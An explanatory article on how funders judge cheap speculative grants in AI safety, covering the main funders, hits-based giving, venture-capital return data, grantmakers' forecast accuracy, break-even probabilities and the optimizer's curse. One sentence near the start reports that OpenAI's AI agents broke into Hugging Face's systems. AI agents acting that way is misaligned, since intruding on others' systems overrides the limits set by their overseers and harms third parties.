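# How funders evaluate cheap speculative bets in AI safety

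## What is a cheap speculative bet, and who funds them in AI safety?

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings and try out training methods to make their behaviour more reliable. Others work on policy or bring people into the field through courses, conferences and videos.

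Most of this work has no paying customer, and philanthropy funds much of it. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaking organisation. Redwood is one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Governments and companies also fund some safety work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a £27 million fund for research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

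A cheap speculative bet is a grant of up to about $50,000 to work that will probably fail, or whose route to any benefit is unclear. A grant of up to about $10,000 is a microgrant. *Out of This Box*, a musical about AI safety, is an example of both. In April 2025 two people together gave it about $10,000 through the funding platform Manifund, according to the grant list in the platform's *Where regrantors give*.

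Four terms recur in arguments about such grants, illustrated here with the musical and invented figures. *Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the show has a one in a hundred chance of doing $2 million worth of good, and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is $20,000. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. If the company would have staged the same show anyway on ticket money, the grant achieved nothing. The *mechanism* is the chain of causes by which a project would reduce risk from AI. For example, a spectator might leave the theatre worried and later take a job in the field. The *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar that a funder will accept. A funder who wants three dollars of good for each dollar spent would reject the musical,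 because its expected value is only two dollars per dollar spent.

### Small, fast and speculative

Small, fast and speculative are separate properties of a grant, but they are easy to confuse because the same programs often make grants with all three. In April 2026 Ryan Kidd, who makes grants through Manifund, paid $502 for a researcher to travel from China to ControlConf, an AI safety conference. The grant was small but not speculative, since it was clear what the money would buy, and it would have been just as small if Kidd had taken three months to decide.

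A fast grant is one that a funder decides on within days or a few weeks of receiving a short application. It can be large. Lightspeed Grants, a program launched in 2023, promised quick funding for requests from $5,000 to $5 million.

Funding for speculative bets can be slow and come in large amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes six to eight months to complete a main grant round. Yet its funder, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has funded longevity research and advocacy for the legal rights of rivers, as the grantmaker Oliver Habryka noted in *Lightcone Commons*.

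Evidence about one of these properties is not evidence about the others. For example, finding that quick decisions are about as good as slow ones would not show whether long shots are worth funding.

### The funders and their sizes

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest of these funders and mostly funds projects much larger than a cheap bet. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) shows the scale of its resources, since that sum is for global health alone. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving looked for founders of ambitious new initiatives in 2026 through *Project Tailwind*.

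For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place to send a small, unusual proposal. It is part of EA Funds, which belongs to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Since 2017, the LTFF has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million.

Manifund works through regrantors, people who each get a budget from donors and spend it at their own discretion. Manifund reported that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. The platform also handles payments for ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander runs from his blog Astral Codex Ten and which funds projects in many fields, including AI safety. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander counted 654 applications and 42 grants.

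Two newer programs make the smallest grants. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches courses on AI safety, makes Rapid Grants, mostly to people who have taken or helped to teach those courses. The grants usually pay for computing time. The AI researcher Leo Gao gives $10,000 at a time and looks for ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. Gao's announcement, quoted in Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, describes them as "big if true". Gao had made ten such grants by July 2026.

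| Funder | Usual grant size | Source of money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of millions | Mainly Good Ventures | Active and growing |
| LTFF | About $43,000 on average | Individual donors | Closing; EA Funds has opened a successor |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No fixed size; $20–40 million in total for 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | Active |
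| Manifund | $5,000–$50,000, with many smaller | Donors, and some regrantors' own money | Active; raising $2–5 million for its 2026 program |
| ACX Grants | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Scott Alexander and readers | 42 grants in the 2025 round |
| BlueDot Impact Rapid Grants | A few hundred dollars; ceiling now $10,000 | BlueDot Impact | Active, with a wider scope |
| Leo Gao's microgrants | $10,000 | Gao | Open to applications at any time, as of July 2026 |

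SFF also makes speculation grants at any time of year, alongside its main round. Individual grantmakers picked by Tallinn or an adviser approve these grants, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval. But SFF will not fund a lone researcher who lacks a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that takes in the money on the researcher's behalf. Many of the people who want a few thousand dollars are lone researchers without a sponsor.

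Grants range from $50 to $160 million. One regrantor on Manifund's list made two grants of $50, and Kidd's $502 is also near the bottom. BlueDot's first 77 Rapid Grants totalled just over $50,000, or about $650 each. The $160 million grant went from Coefficient Giving to Resolution, an AI safety organisation, and Manifund describes it as Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever. It is more than four times the total the LTFF gave out in nine years.

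Grant sizes can also vary widely within one program. Manifund lists 146 grants for its 2025 cycle, which ran to June 2026. About half were for $5,000 or less and three-quarters were for $10,000 or less. Only six were for more than $50,000, but they took about a third of the money. So nearly all of a program's grants can be cheap bets while much of its budget goes to larger ones, and the average grant size doesn't show this.

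### From the Long-Term Future Fund to the programs of 2026

The LTFF's departing head recalled in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few others were making grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017. Its rounds of late 2018 and early 2019 already included many cheap speculative bets. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 recipients who shared $875,150, and 18 of them got $50,000 or less. Robert Miles got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Several people got $30,000 each for independent research that would be hard to explain to an outsider.

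The fund's managers were open about their doubts. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, asked for money to work on limiting the side effects of an AI system's actions. Habryka, who recommended the $30,000 grant, thought the research very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems. Habryka backed the grant because of how Turner worked, and probably would not have done so without other researchers' greater enthusiasm for the research itself. Habryka had the least confidence in the round's smallest grant, $10,000 to Orpheus Lummis for a period of self-study, but was comfortable checking it less because it was small and unlikely to do harm.

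Grants to individuals caused legal trouble even then. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve each payment, rejected a $20,000 grant for a project to prevent burnout because the request did not meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual. The applicant revised the request, but the Centre judged it outside the fund's scope, and a private donor paid instead.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and AI safety lost a large source of funding. That month Leong, Morenikeji and Kristoffersson (2022) offered $6,000 of their own money in *AI Safety Microgrant Round*, with no grant above $2,000. The application form took under 15 minutes, and shortlisted applicants would get a call within two weeks of the deadline. The three called the round a proof of concept and aimed it at requests too small to be worth an established fund's overheads.

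Leong and colleagues looked for projects that needed little money, but not especially for long shots. They limited themselves to projects that build up the field, such as local courses and study groups, because they expected most technical projects to be much harder to judge. They also ruled out anything with a significant risk of harm. Their examples were two course facilitators at $1,000 each and a logo for AI safety.

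They worried more about counterfactual impact. In many cases, they wrote, a small grant makes little difference. They did not want to put $2,000 into a project that needed $8,000 and had not found the rest, or to pay for an eleventh place on a fellowship that already had ten. Their rule was that a grant should cover at least a quarter of a project's cost or change what kind of project it was. A $200 grant could meet that rule. One of the three had paid half the price of ten maths lessons for a student, who then had enough evidence of progress to win a grant for more lessons.

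The round was never repeated. Asked later whether it was still going, one of the organisers replied that it had been a one-off and that there was no need for another because other groups were now running grant rounds.

By 2026 several programs offered small grants. Besides Gao's and BlueDot's, a new site, grantmaking.ai, opened a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. In July Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, review the same applications and split the cost of projects they agree on. Habryka expected the first round to pay out $15–25 million. Funders can also give chosen people a budget for immediate grants of, say, $10,000. If funders back the same project in the next round, money from that round repays the grant.

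The LTFF decided in August 2026 to close, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* records the closure of a second fund in the same area, run by Longview Philanthropy. The LTFF's managers had other work they thought more valuable, and the grants its head had been most excited about, such as those to individuals, often brought the most legal risk for the host charity, much as in 2019. Money was not the reason for the LTFF's closure. About $2.8 million of its remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which expects most of its grants to be under $150,000.

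These programs are preparing for much more money. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimated that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. The money could also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the AI company employees who are now becoming donors, hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a fall in the value of AI companies would hurt most of the field's funders at once.

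EA Funds sees the prospect of much more funding as a reason to make small grants now. Large donors need organisations that can absorb large grants, and most new organisations start with a small one. A first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs, but many institutional funders do not make grants that small. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to return little or nothing, and is counting on an occasional large success to make up for the rest.

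## Why would a funder accept that most grants fail?

The best-known answer is Holden Karnofsky's April 2016 essay *Hits-based giving*. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) at the time, and he wrote the essay to explain why its staff would back work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

Karnofsky began with expected value. Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and another of the same size has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so Karnofsky counted them as equally good. This reasoning makes a funder indifferent to risk, but it gives no reason to seek out long shots. The reason to seek them is a guess that a few enormous successes account for a large share of all the good philanthropy does. If that guess is right, a funder who avoids failure also misses much of that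 good.

### The argument for hits

Karnofsky supported the guess with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on better crops for poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession without being able to predict whether they would succeed. According to the political scientist Steven Teles, they did. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects and left open whether the effects were good.

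McCormick's funding of the pill looks like a cheap bet. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, put her cheque at $40,000, though a dollar in the 1950s bought more than ten times what it buys now. They claim only that the pill would not have arrived when it did without McCormick, so the counterfactual impact of the cheque is the value of having the pill some years sooner.

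A list of successes cannot show how often such bets succeed. Karnofsky assumed many failures for each success but had no count of them. The essay's other two arguments do not depend on such a count. Foundations can back ideas that governments could not defend to voters and companies could not sell, so they are best suited to funding long shots. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, already make their living by backing long shots.

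Karnofsky then asked whether common rules of good judgement would have ruled out something like the Green Revolution, and gave up several that might have. Karnofsky argued that funders looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, because it is expensive to gather and an idea that already has it has usually found other funders. They also should not require a high chance of success, defer to experts, avoid controversies or expect to convince outsiders in writing. Karnofsky also declined to put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Karnofsky shared a house with friends who were also interested in effective giving, and thought that barring friends from giving advice or seeking grants would shut out some of the best ideas.

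Most of the remaining safeguards require the funder to know the field well. Funders should pick important, neglected problems where progress is possible, and weigh a grant's best plausible outcome against its worst. One person with deep knowledge of the field should make the decision, since a committee tends to settle on grants that are merely defensible. That person should disclose personal ties, look for the best counterarguments and find out why nobody else has funded the project. Otherwise, a funder with a shallow understanding will end up with the projects that better-informed funders turned down. These safeguards suit a large foundation with specialist staff, but they are harder to apply to a $5,000 grant, because a week of a specialist's work can cost about as much as the grant.

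The funder has since become more cautious. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later page based on the essay, keeps the comparison of the two $1 million grants but adds that the funder's staff suspect their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. They treat great uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer safer grants, and they turn down a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. A cheap speculative bet, such as a musical, can pass that test because anyone can recognise the finished work, even if it's unclear how it would reduce risk from AI.

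In a late 2025 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, also described a change of view. Berger had expected the best grants to be either well proven or very risky, but now thinks good grants exist anywhere between those extremes, including in policy advocacy and scientific research.

### A portfolio of 100 small grants

In an invented example, a funder makes 100 grants of $10,000 each, or $1 million in total. Ninety achieve nothing, nine do good worth exactly what they cost ($90,000 in all), and one does good worth 200 times its cost ($2 million). The portfolio returns about 2.1 times its cost, and 96% of that comes from the one grant. If that grant had also achieved nothing, the portfolio would have returned 0.09 times its cost.

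The funder cannot count on getting that one hit. If each grant has a 1% chance of being a hit, the chance that 100 grants all miss is 0.99^100, or 37%. For 20 grants, it is 82%.

A worse funder might have only one hit in every 300 grants. If everything else is the same, its program returns about 76 cents of good per dollar on average and should close. The table compares the two funders.

| Grants made | Total cost | Chance of no hit, better funder (1 in 100) | Chance of no hit, worse funder (1 in 300) |
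|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200,000 | 82% | 94% |
| 50 | $500,000 | 61% | 85% |
| 100 | $1 million | 37% | 72% |
| 300 | $3 million | 5% | 37% |

Twenty grants without a hit are almost no evidence of whether the better or the worse funder made them. Even 100 grants without a hit are only about twice as likely to come from the worse funder. A record with a hit can be just as misleading, because the worse funder has a 28% chance of at least one hit in 100 grants and would then appear to have doubled its money.

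Most small-grant programs in AI safety are too young to judge by their hits. If one grant in 100 is a hit, there is a 90% chance that Leo Gao's first ten grants would contain none. The Long-Term Future Fund is an exception because it has made about 820 grants. At the same rate, about eight of them should be hits, and the chance of none is below one in a thousand.

All of these figures assume that grants succeed or fail independently. Grants that depend on the same idea about how AI will develop would tend to fail together, so an observer would learn less from a long list of them than the table suggests.

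### Are returns really this unequal?

Venture capital has the best records of how speculative bets turn out. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) looked at American startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but those produced about half of all gross returns. The final values of many companies that went bankrupt or were sold quietly are estimates, but the result held under a wide range of assumptions.

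Another dataset, from the investment firm Correlation Ventures, covers more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports that almost two-thirds of them lost money and about 4% returned more than ten times the investment. The biotech investment blog LifeSciVC reports from the same source that, outside biotech, only about one financing in 300 returned more than 50 times the investment.

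Returns on inventions are also lopsided. *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compared eight data sets on inventions and innovations, including patents, from companies and universities. The top tenth of each set accounted for between 48% and 93% of its returns.

So Karnofsky's premise holds for investment and invention, but the hypothetical portfolio is much more extreme than either. The best 1% of its grants produce 96% of its value. One grant in 100 is a 200-fold success, while only about one venture capital investment in 300 achieves even a 50-fold success. A donor who expects to do as well as the hypothetical portfolio has to believe that hits in philanthropy are more common than in venture capital, or much larger. They could well be larger, because investors earn returns only from what customers will pay for, while a vaccine or a method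 for making AI safer also benefits people who never pay for it.

The possible size of a hit matters a great deal. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) describes venture returns with a power law, a curve on which very large returns are rare but never impossible. The chance that an investment returns more than x times its cost is (0.35 ÷ x) raised to the power 1.05, which is about 3% for ten times and about 0.3% for 100 times.

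The average return then depends on the ceiling, the largest return considered possible. With a ceiling of 50 times the investment, the average is about 1.9 times. A ceiling of 1,000 raises it to about 2.6, and with no ceiling it is above 7. An investor can base the ceiling on past results, since the largest returns of the past two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the investment. A donor who values a grant by its chance of preventing human extinction has no such record and has to choose a ceiling, which largely determines the estimated average return.

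### Can anyone pick the hits?

Unequal returns are harder to accept because experts struggle to predict the biggest successes. Kerr and colleagues studied the records of one large, successful venture firm whose partners had scored each company when they first invested in it. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The partners had scored their biggest winners no differently from their failures. However, the study covered only how they ranked companies the firm had already selected, so it doesn't show whether they were good at rejecting the worst proposals.

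In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) asked the same question about whole portfolios. Using data on about 8,200 investors and 26,500 startups, they replaced each investor's choices with random ones from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real portfolios contained slightly fewer complete failures than the random ones but were no more likely to do extremely well. Even the top-ranked investors did no better than the luckiest of an equal number of random pickers would have done.

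The random choices also came from startups that some venture capitalist had already backed, so this result too concerns choices among approved candidates. Knicker and colleagues had no data on sale prices, so they measured success by how much a company raised in its next funding round compared with the previous one. Any company that raised nothing within three years scored zero, so one that became profitable and needed no more money would count as a failure. Even so, the study undermines the common inference in philanthropy that one famous early grant shows the good judgement of whoever made it.

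Venture capitalists cope with poor foresight by investing in stages. Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so nobody should fund it outright. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of passing a cheap test, and a 10% chance of success if it passes. After a pass, the project is worth $1,000 on average and still costs $110, a gain of $890. Since the project passes only one time in ten, the test is worth running if it costs less than $89, even though the overall chance of success is still 1%.

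A small first grant can be a test of this kind. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger gives the example of MATS, which was a student side project when it received its first $250,000 in 2019 and is now a large AI safety research fellowship. But a test is useful only if its result is clear and someone has the money to act on it. If nobody examines the outcome of a $5,000 grant, it can't guide later funding, so the grant is an all-or-nothing bet.

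### Where the comparison with investing fails

A venture fund eventually learns what its shares are worth by selling them, but the results of a grant are not sold. In the hypothetical portfolio, the successful grant's value of 200 times its cost would therefore be an estimate, often the funder's own, and a critic could put it at 20 times its cost or at zero.

A successful grant also returns no money to the funder. Google's early investors got back hundreds of times their stake and could invest again, but a philanthropic success makes up for failed grants only by doing enough good to outweigh the total cost. A program whose successes arrive late therefore needs donors who will keep paying through years of apparent failure. Grants can even leave the world worse off than if the money had not been spent, whereas an investor can lose no more than the stake.

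### Failure as an excuse

The main objection to hits-based giving is that a funder who has announced that most grants will fail can excuse every failure. Once the money is spent, a careless grant or a favour to a friend looks the same as a well-chosen grant that was unlucky. If one grant in 100 is expected to be a hit, a program has to make about 300 without a hit before its record is strong evidence against it, and few donors would wait that long. Karnofsky partly conceded this, acknowledging that funders who follow the essay will often look overconfident and underinformed, and run a real risk of being so.

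One remedy is to write down the reasons for each grant when it is made, so that critics can judge the decision by what the funder knew then. Open Philanthropy aimed to publish the main pros and cons, the most important premises and the process its staff had followed. But Karnofsky worried that staff would favour grants that were easy to explain, so staff made the decision first and other people wrote the public account afterwards.

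Karnofsky described a further internal limit at a public event, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017). Each program officer was to aim to spend about half of the money on grants that the two final decision-makers agreed with, and another 40% on grants whose merits the two could at least imagine. The last 10% could go to grants that made no sense to them. This rule allows odd ideas but caps spending on them. The cap works less well for cheap bets, because a tenth of a large budget can pay for hundreds of them.

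Another remedy is to review the whole portfolio instead of arguing about single grants. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed such a study. Coefficient Giving has come closest to an answer in Berger's letter, where Berger admits having struggled for years to describe the funder's record crisply. The biggest wins listed there include better conditions for more than 3 billion farm animals and early support for AI safety and the movement to build more housing. The funder also lists disappointments on its website, such as genetic technology against malaria that has not yet saved lives and pandemic policies that never got most of their proposed funding.

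These lists are good evidence that large successes happen. They don't show the overall return on the more than $4 billion that Coefficient Giving had distributed by late 2025, because the funder chose the examples and did not value every grant. One of the largest successes came from well-tested global health programs rather than long shots. Coefficient Giving credits its grants to those programs with saving over 100,000 lives.

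### How accurate are grantmakers' forecasts?

The remaining remedy, making predictions before the money goes out, has produced the most data. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, its staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016. A grantmaker might predict a 70% chance that a group will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) counted 2,850 such predictions, of which staff had marked 743 as true or false.

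Prieto first checked calibration, which is good when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration was reasonable overall, with predictions between 60% and 70% coming true 66% of the time, for example. The exception was predictions above 90%, of which only five out of eight came true. In later comments, Prieto ran further tests and found weak evidence of general overconfidence.

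A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless for choosing grants. If half of all projects meet their goals, someone who gives every project a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good project from a bad one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell projects apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217.

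That is only a little better than guessing. The staff were weakest at telling projects apart, scoring 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25 for this ability. They wrote most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto thought spending more time on each might help but was unsure whether it would be worth the effort. The figures could also overstate the staff's accuracy, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it as well, and another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring.

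Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting research in March 2026, though its grantmakers still forecast the outcomes of their own grants. It does not seem to have published a second check of how accurate those forecasts are. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, has published a newer check of its own forecasts. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too optimistic about likely events, slightly too pessimistic about unlikely ones, and often too optimistic about how soon things would happen.

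Cost-effectiveness matters most but is hard to check, as one of GiveWell's forecasts shows. In January 2022, its researchers gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 they would rate a water-treatment program at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. When the date came, they could not score the forecast because they did not have enough new data to update the rating.

Most of Open Philanthropy's predictions avoided this problem because they were about simpler things, such as hiring or whether staff would want to renew a grant. A project can meet all such goals and still do no good. The records also can't show whether anyone can recognise a 1% chance of a hit, because staff had scored only 44 predictions in the lowest band, from 0% to 10%. Those forecasts averaged 6%, so two or three of the events would have been expected to happen, but five did.

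## How can a grant be valued when nobody knows how it would work?

A funder who cannot forecast a project's chance of success can still calculate how high that chance would have to be to justify the grant. This *break-even probability* is the cost of the grant divided by the value of the outcome if the project succeeds. For example, one real grant gave $5,000 for AI-written novels about well-behaved AI. If success in a project of that size would be worth $100 million to the funder, the break-even probability is 5,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. The funder can justify the grant without knowing how the project would work, as long as its chance of success is higher than that.

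The $100 million could come from a price on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how much it is worth to cut that risk by 0.01 percentage points. If the answer is $100 million, the $5,000 grant has to lower the risk by five in a billion on average. The question used an estimate of about one in a million for the risk from asteroids this century, so at the same price a funder should pay at most $1 million to remove that risk completely.

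The break-even test is too easy to pass. A project that barely passes does one dollar of good per dollar spent, and the funder has better uses for the money. The funder who rejected the musical had a bar of three dollars of good per dollar. To meet that bar, the project needs a 3 in 20,000 chance of success, or about 1 in 6,700. If other applicants offer 20 dollars of good per dollar, it needs a 1 in 1,000 chance.

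The chance of success is also a guess. If it is 1 in 2,000, the grant does ten dollars of good per dollar spent, on average. If it is 1 in 200,000, the grant does ten cents of good. Nobody has a long enough record of similar projects to tell which chance is closer to the truth.

The required chance also falls with the price. A $50 project aimed at the same outcome needs only a 1 in 2 million chance, so almost any cheap idea can pass if its author names a grand enough goal. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, presents an extreme case in a dialogue. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of the mathematician Blaise Pascal for a £2 pint. The stranger explains that the brewery also develops vaccines, has the only defence against a coming plague, and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance of happening, and the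 £2 a one in a million chance of saving the vaccine. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so he buys the pint because it saves ten lives in expectation.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, the projects it chooses will tend to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and explained this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, someone chooses between three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit, which means about two-thirds of errors are smaller than one unit. The person picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, although the option is worth zero.

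If the options differ in true value, the chooser usually picks the best one and is less disappointed by it. When the true values are one unit apart, the chooser picks correctly 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 units on average, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their earlier paper. The earlier paper gave 0.22 units because of a simulation error. When the true values are three units apart, the chooser picks correctly 98% of the time and overestimates by only 0.07 units.

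The more options a funder compares, the more the highest estimate tends to overstate an option's value. If 30 options are equally good and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the highest estimate will be about two units too high on average. Making many grants doesn't solve the problem. ACX Grants funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. If all 654 had been equally good and the estimates had errors of the same size, the 42 with the highest estimates would still have looked about two units better than they were, on average.

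The curse also favours the least understood projects, because a rougher estimate is more likely to be much too high. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks 30 charities, half "grounded" and half "speculative", by estimated lives saved per million dollars. Both kinds had the same average true effect and the same spread, a standard deviation of 100 lives. But the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the grounded charities and 200 for the speculative ones. Over 10,000 runs, a speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and about 70% of the time the evaluator would have done better to choose the other kind. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate.

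This case against speculative grants depends on the assumption that speculative charities vary no more in their true effects than grounded ones. Funders who hope for hits believe that speculative projects vary much more. titotal points out that if the errors are twice as large but the true effects are also twice as spread out, the estimates deserve the same trust as before. So the disagreement is about how much speculative projects differ in value. The returns on venture capital and inventions suggest that the differences can be large, but nobody has measured them for small AI safety grants.

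Alexander Berger wrote in the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you* that the optimizer's curse is an issue for Coefficient Giving too. He sees it as one reason to divide a budget between several views of what matters most, rather than give everything to the cause with the highest estimate.

### Adjusting a rough estimate

In 2011, five years before the essay on hits, Holden Karnofsky criticized the naive use of such estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He was responding to donors who multiplied several guesses together, treated the result as the value of a donation, and ranked charities by that number alone, without considering how well founded it was. He objected that this gives charities no reason to be open about their results and donors no reason to investigate a claim that already looks spectacular.

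Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled such cases by averaging each beer's real reviews with ten imaginary ones, all set at the site's average rating, which was 3.66 stars at the time. By that formula, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

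Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse works in the same way. It is a form of *shrinkage*, which means moving a noisy estimate towards the average of similar projects, and moving it further the noisier it is. The adjusted value is a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the estimate is

spread² ÷ (spread² + error²),

where the spread is the standard deviation of true values among similar projects and the error is the standard deviation of the estimate's mistakes. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the equivalent formula for Karnofsky's essay. In titotal's simulation, the weight is 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. After this adjustment, the evaluator chose the better kind about 75% of the time.

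Funders usually estimate a grant's value by multiplying several guesses, so the estimate is more likely to be wrong by a factor of ten than by a fixed number of dollars. A logarithmic scale is therefore useful, with 1 times the funding bar at 0, 10 times at 1 and 100 times at 2. Suppose similar projects centre on 1 times the bar with a spread of 0.5 on this scale, so that about two-thirds of them are worth between 0.3 and 3 times the bar. A rough estimate puts a new project at 100 times the bar, with an error of 1, so the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

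The weight on the estimate is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 0.2. The adjusted value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 on the log scale, and 10^0.4 is about 2.5. So the project is equally likely to be worth more or less than 2.5 times the bar. Its mean value is about 4.3 times the bar, because the small chance of a very large value raises the average. A funder who follows expected value should use the mean.

The project is still a good bet, but probably far less valuable than estimated. It has a 19% chance of being worse than the bar and only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being worth at least 100 times the bar. The rough estimate adds surprisingly little. Even without it, a project from this group would be worth 1.9 times the bar on average, because a few very good projects raise the mean.

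These results depend heavily on the two numbers the funder has to assume. In every row of this table, the original estimate is 100 times the bar.

| Spread among similar projects (log10) | Error in the estimate (log10) | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.3 times the bar | 1.5 times the bar |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 38 |

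Doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 raises the mean almost ninefold. Two funders can therefore read the same application and agree on a rough estimate, but disagree about whether the project is good or extraordinary because only one of them expects occasional huge successes.

Such a disagreement is hard to settle with data because a funder sees only estimates, which reflect both real differences between projects and errors. Estimates can also share an error, for example about when powerful AI will arrive. Shared errors change the ranking less, so a correction that treats all errors as independent will go too far. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) questions whether anyone can apply the correction properly to poorly understood projects, and argues that some kinds of uncertainty shouldn't be described with precise probabilities.

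Karnofsky largely agreed that a formal adjustment is too difficult in most real cases, and relied instead on intuition and on whether several unrelated arguments supported the same conclusion. But Karnofsky rejected the common shortcut of dividing every optimistic estimate by 10 or 100. The right discount depends on how far the claim is from normal experience and how weak its support is. In the example above, shrinkage reduces the claim of 100 times the bar to a median of about 2.5 times, a 40-fold discount. An equally rough claim of 10,000 times the bar shrinks to about 6 times, a discount of about 1,600-fold.

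A funder can sometimes base the discount on evidence. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13 because the evidence of higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. A funder considering a cheap speculative bet rarely has even one experiment to base a discount on.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

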